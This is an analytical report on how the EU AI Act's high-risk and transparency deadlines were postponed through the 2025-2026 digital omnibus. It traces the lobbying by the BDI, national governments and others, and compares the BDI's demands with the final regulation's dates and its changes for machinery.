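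A general pause was also less feasible than a narrower one, because the GPAI duties were four weeks away and Parliament and the member states had too little time to amend the Act. The Code's publication on 10 July removed the main argument in the Champions letter for delaying these duties, and they began on 2 August as planned. The Commission did compromise on supervision by promising leniency towards signatories in the first year, which came close to the grace period that Bitkom and BusinessEurope wanted.

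The BDI published its own demand on GPAI eleven days after Regnier's refusal and wanted it included in a package that would not appear until later in the year. The GPAI duties would already be in force by then, so the EU would have had to suspend them rather than postpone them.

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were still 13 months away, which left time to legislate, and the standards they depended on were missing. Zenner also expected a new date to take less time to negotiate than major revisions.

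The Commission fell behind its own timetable. In early August, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, expected a decision on the high-risk rules no earlier than September, and wrote that the wait had left companies uncertain and given opponents of the rules a chance to lobby. In September, the Commission official Yvo Volman told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, according to Newswav's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. His statement did not exclude a partial one. In November, Virkkunen told reporters that the standards had to be ready a year before the high-risk phase began, according to Euronews (2025). For Annex III, that meant August 2025, a date the standards committee had already missed.

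## How the digital omnibus postponed part of the Act

In public, the Commission defended the original timetable well into the autumn of 2025. On 16 September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and author of an EU report on competitiveness, called for a pause of the high-risk rules (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*). A week later Virkkunen said she would like to keep the dates, but the Commission was already weighing a "stop the clock" proposal for November or December (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*).

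The European Commission's call for evidence on its digital simplification package ran from 16 September to 14 October and received 513 responses. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises them. Several business representatives wanted later dates for high-risk systems, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for a delay. Small and medium-sized companies asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law.

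### Who pushed for a delay

Denmark held the Council presidency in the second half of 2025. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said on 10 October that a pause was legitimate because companies lacked the standards they needed to comply. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she told Stieffatre in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported a pause, but the Commission still showed little interest in reopening the issue. The presidency chairs the talks among governments, so the Commission could at least expect the chair to be receptive to a proposal.

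Stieffatre also reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, called the debate a "vicious circle" and warned that talk of a pause could lead member states to put off appointing their supervisory authorities. The Commission later cited the late appointment of these authorities as one reason for the delay.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, asked for more time on 27 May 2025, according to Table.Media. In October, his ministry requested a one-year delay in a draft paper, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*. The federal government then sent Brussels a wish list of more than ten pages, asking for one more year for both Annex I and Annex III, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*.

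France joined Germany in supporting a one-year delay on 18 November, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said at a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty (Brandstätter, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*, 2025). The Commission presented its proposal the next day, and a leaked draft already contained the date of December 2027 for uses such as CV screening (Euronews, *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, 2025). The two governments therefore spoke too late to set the date, and they asked for a shorter delay than the draft offered, but their support mattered more for the proposal's chances in the Council.

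Germany's October letter came early enough to have had some effect, and the Commission proposed a delay of up to a year for Annex I, the length Germany had requested. But the Commission could have chosen a round number like a year without the letter, and its proposed delay for Annex III was up to four months longer than Germany's request.

The US government wanted changes as well. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) cites a Financial Times report in which a senior EU official said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) describes the American pressure in almost the same words, so the two articles are probably not independent. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* also mentions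 US pressure. The official's remark is good evidence of contact, but not of what Washington asked for or received. The Commission did not propose to suspend the GPAI duties, which affect American model makers more directly than the high-risk rules do.

There is less evidence for the BDI's influence. According to *Digitalregulierung der EU innovationsfreundlicher ausgestalten (Digital Simplification Package)* (2025), an entry in Germany's public lobbying register (the Lobbyregister), the federation sent its July paper to members of the Bundestag and to the interior, digital and economy ministries on 15 July. The digital ministry therefore had the BDI's demands more than three months before its own draft became public. The register covers only lobbying of the German parliament and government, not of the Commission, and the entry doesn't show that anyone acted on the paper. Wildberger had spoken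 out seven weeks before the BDI's paper, and the German government then asked for half the delay the BDI wanted. The government and the BDI both objected to the computing threshold for systemic risk, but many others had also objected to it.

The Commission justified the postponement by saying that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the dates would raise costs. These problems gave it a reason to act regardless of who had called for a delay, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one campaigner.

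### A starting date that depended on the Commission

On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the AI Act's timetable and many of its other rules. The start of the high-risk duties would depend on a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would start six months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I systems. If the decision came late or never, they would start on a final date anyway.

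Suppose the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the support was ready:

| | Annex III | Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start after the confirmation | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| Final date without a confirmation | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The maker of recruitment software would have had six months to apply the standards, and its duties would have started six months before the final date. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when the Annex III duties started, because the final date would have arrived before the six months were over. For Annex I, the cut-off was 2 August 2027.

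The proposal set final dates for ending this standards-linked postponement but did not specify what counted as adequate support. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, mention harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown based on its own guidelines, which give companies no presumption of conformity.

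The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, although opponents of a delay had asked for one in July. It argued that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But it could have compared a trigger with a fixed date, and Parliament and the Council soon made a different choice from the Commission's. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

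### The BDI turns to a fixed date

The BDI (2026) responded on 23 February. It called the proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient, and asked for four changes to the timetable:

- a fixed date instead of the Commission's trigger
- 24 more months for all high-risk duties, under both Annex I and Annex III, with fines deferred for as long
- a separate, fast-tracked law for the new dates
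- 12 more months for certain transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content

The BDI argued that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and that even one typically takes at least 12 months to implement. It said that allowing six months between the finished standards and the Annex III duties would therefore delay products and reduce investment. The 12-month estimate is a good argument against six months but a weaker one for 24, because the BDI does not explain how many standards a company can work on at once.

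In July 2025 the BDI had wanted transition periods to depend on the standards. The Commission later proposed a version of that idea, but the BDI rejected it because the Commission alone could decide when the periods started and companies could not plan. Niestadt reports that Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, instead asked for a longer period, one year from the availability of the standards. CCIA Europe, like the BDI, moved away from its 2025 position and wanted the Commission's final dates to be fixed deadlines.

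The BDI also dropped its demand to postpone the GPAI duties, which had applied since August 2025. In its February paper, it asks only for a more flexible threshold for systemic risk.

The BDI wanted a separate law because it could be passed faster. Parliament and the governments had a little over five months until 2 August 2026, and the BDI considered it unrealistic that they would agree on the whole omnibus by then. If they didn't, the Annex III duties would start on that date, with most of the standards still missing.

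### From the proposal to the law

The Council agreed on its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's two lead committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Both removed the trigger and turned the Commission's final dates into fixed deadlines. The BDI thus got a postponement to a fixed date, as it wanted, but not for the length of time it wanted. Its paper was one of several calls for a fixed date, and Niestadt does not link the change to any of them in describing the two positions.

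Once the dates were agreed, the hardest dispute was over products already covered by their own safety laws. Talks between Parliament and the Council broke down over this at the end of April, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026). During the negotiations, Holger Lösch, the BDI's deputy director general, demanded that the EU remove AI in machinery from the Act altogether. He also warned against using the transition periods as "a political pressure tool". The dispute delayed the new dates too, because they were part of the same package. A separate law for the dates would have avoided this delay, but it would have contained nothing for machine builders. The approaching deadline also gave both sides a reason to settle.

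Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks, Reuters (2026) reported. Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old Annex III deadline. The BDI was wrong that the procedure could not finish in time. But cautious companies had to keep preparing for the August deadline until the last weeks, so they gained less from the postponement than its length suggests.

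The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for obligations under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. If a standard is cited in the Official Journal after 2 December 2026, makers of Annex III systems will therefore have less than the 12 months the BDI considers necessary before their obligations start.

The delay affects some products even after the new start dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the law's recitals, this exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A lift maker that launches a model with an AI safety component in July 2028 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August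 2030 regardless. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later dates let more products qualify. The BDI wanted the rule on types and models in the article itself, where it would have been binding, but the legislators left it in the recitals.

### What changed for machinery

The law moves the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. This has several consequences for an industrial press that stops when somebody reaches into it.

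The AI Act still determines whether the press contains a high-risk system, but its requirements no longer apply to the press directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself and which Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Annex I duties start for other products. Until there are suitable standards under machinery law, the maker can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards and have a presumption of conformity.

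The maker of the press will therefore face much the same technical requirements at the same time, but under one law instead of two. However, the Commission does not have to copy the AI Act's duties for companies that use high-risk systems, such as the factory that buys the press. If the delegated acts are late, the AI Act's requirements will not apply in the meantime.

*AI Act Omnibus*, BDI's statement on the May agreement, says that AI systems under the Machinery Regulation will "no longer be automatically classified as high-risk". This is misleading because these systems were previously high-risk only if the product required third-party assessment, and the same test still applies. The agreement instead changed which law contains the requirements.

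The other 11 laws in Section A, including those for medical devices, lifts and toys, stay there. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements for these products because sector law already offers equal or better protection. According to Köver, the European consumer organisation BEUC fears a back door for further deregulation. Under the law, the overall level of protection must not fall, and Parliament or the Council can object within three months. But the Commission will be the first to judge what counts as equal protection.

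The legislators also settled a question the BDI had raised in a footnote in July 2025. If sector law lets a manufacturer assess its own product, the manufacturer does not need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, merely because the product contains a high-risk AI system. The Act's condition about AI standards remains, however, so the manufacturer may still have to hire a notified body if a standard is missing.

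### What the BDI asked for and what it got

The BDI got little of what it wanted on the transparency duties. Providers of generative AI must mark its output so that people can recognise it as artificial, originally from 2 August 2026. The BDI wanted 12 more months for existing and new systems, and for companies that must disclose their use of AI-generated content. It argued that the code of practice on these duties would arrive only weeks before they began. For systems already on the market by the original date, the Commission proposed six more months, Parliament's committees proposed three, and the final law gives four. New systems and disclosing companies get no extra time.

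| Demand | Asked for | Obtained |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III | 24 months, to August 2028 | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | 24 months, to August 2029 | 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
| GPAI duties (2025 only) | 24 months, to August 2027 | None |
| Annex I products out of the Act or under Section B | All products | Machinery moved to Section B, possible relief for the rest |
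| Marking AI-generated content (2026) | 12 months, including new systems | 4 months, to 2 December 2026, for older systems only |
| Disclosing AI-generated content (2026) | 12 months | None |
| Fixed date instead of a trigger (2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Separate law for the new dates (2026) | Yes | No |

The BDI nevertheless welcomed the May agreement. It said the new dates gave companies "much-needed planning certainty" and that several other changes directly reflected input from industry. It mainly complained that companies in many sectors still risked overlapping requirements, and that the actual relief would depend on how the EU carried out the new rules. This is consistent with what companies told Hacker and colleagues.

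Consumer and digital rights groups thought the EU had gone too far. Köver reports that BEUC criticised the machinery rule because people could be harmed when machines outside the Act's supervision fail. That concern is strongest for the period before the Commission's delegated acts apply, and for any requirement they leave out. Reuters reports that other critics saw Europe giving in to Big Tech. The fixed dates could support that view because they are exactly those CCIA Europe had requested, but they came from the Commission's own proposal. The machinery rule mainly helps manufacturers, and the makers of large models got no postponement of their GPAI duties.

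Others thought the EU had done too little. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope complains that efforts to cut burdens are "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks, though he is speaking of the EU's whole simplification drive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes to the AI Act more cosmetic than real, because they postpone what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems without correcting them. That is largely true of Annex III, where makers of recruitment software, for example, will face nearly the same requirements 16 months later, but less true for machine builders, who will be covered by a different law.
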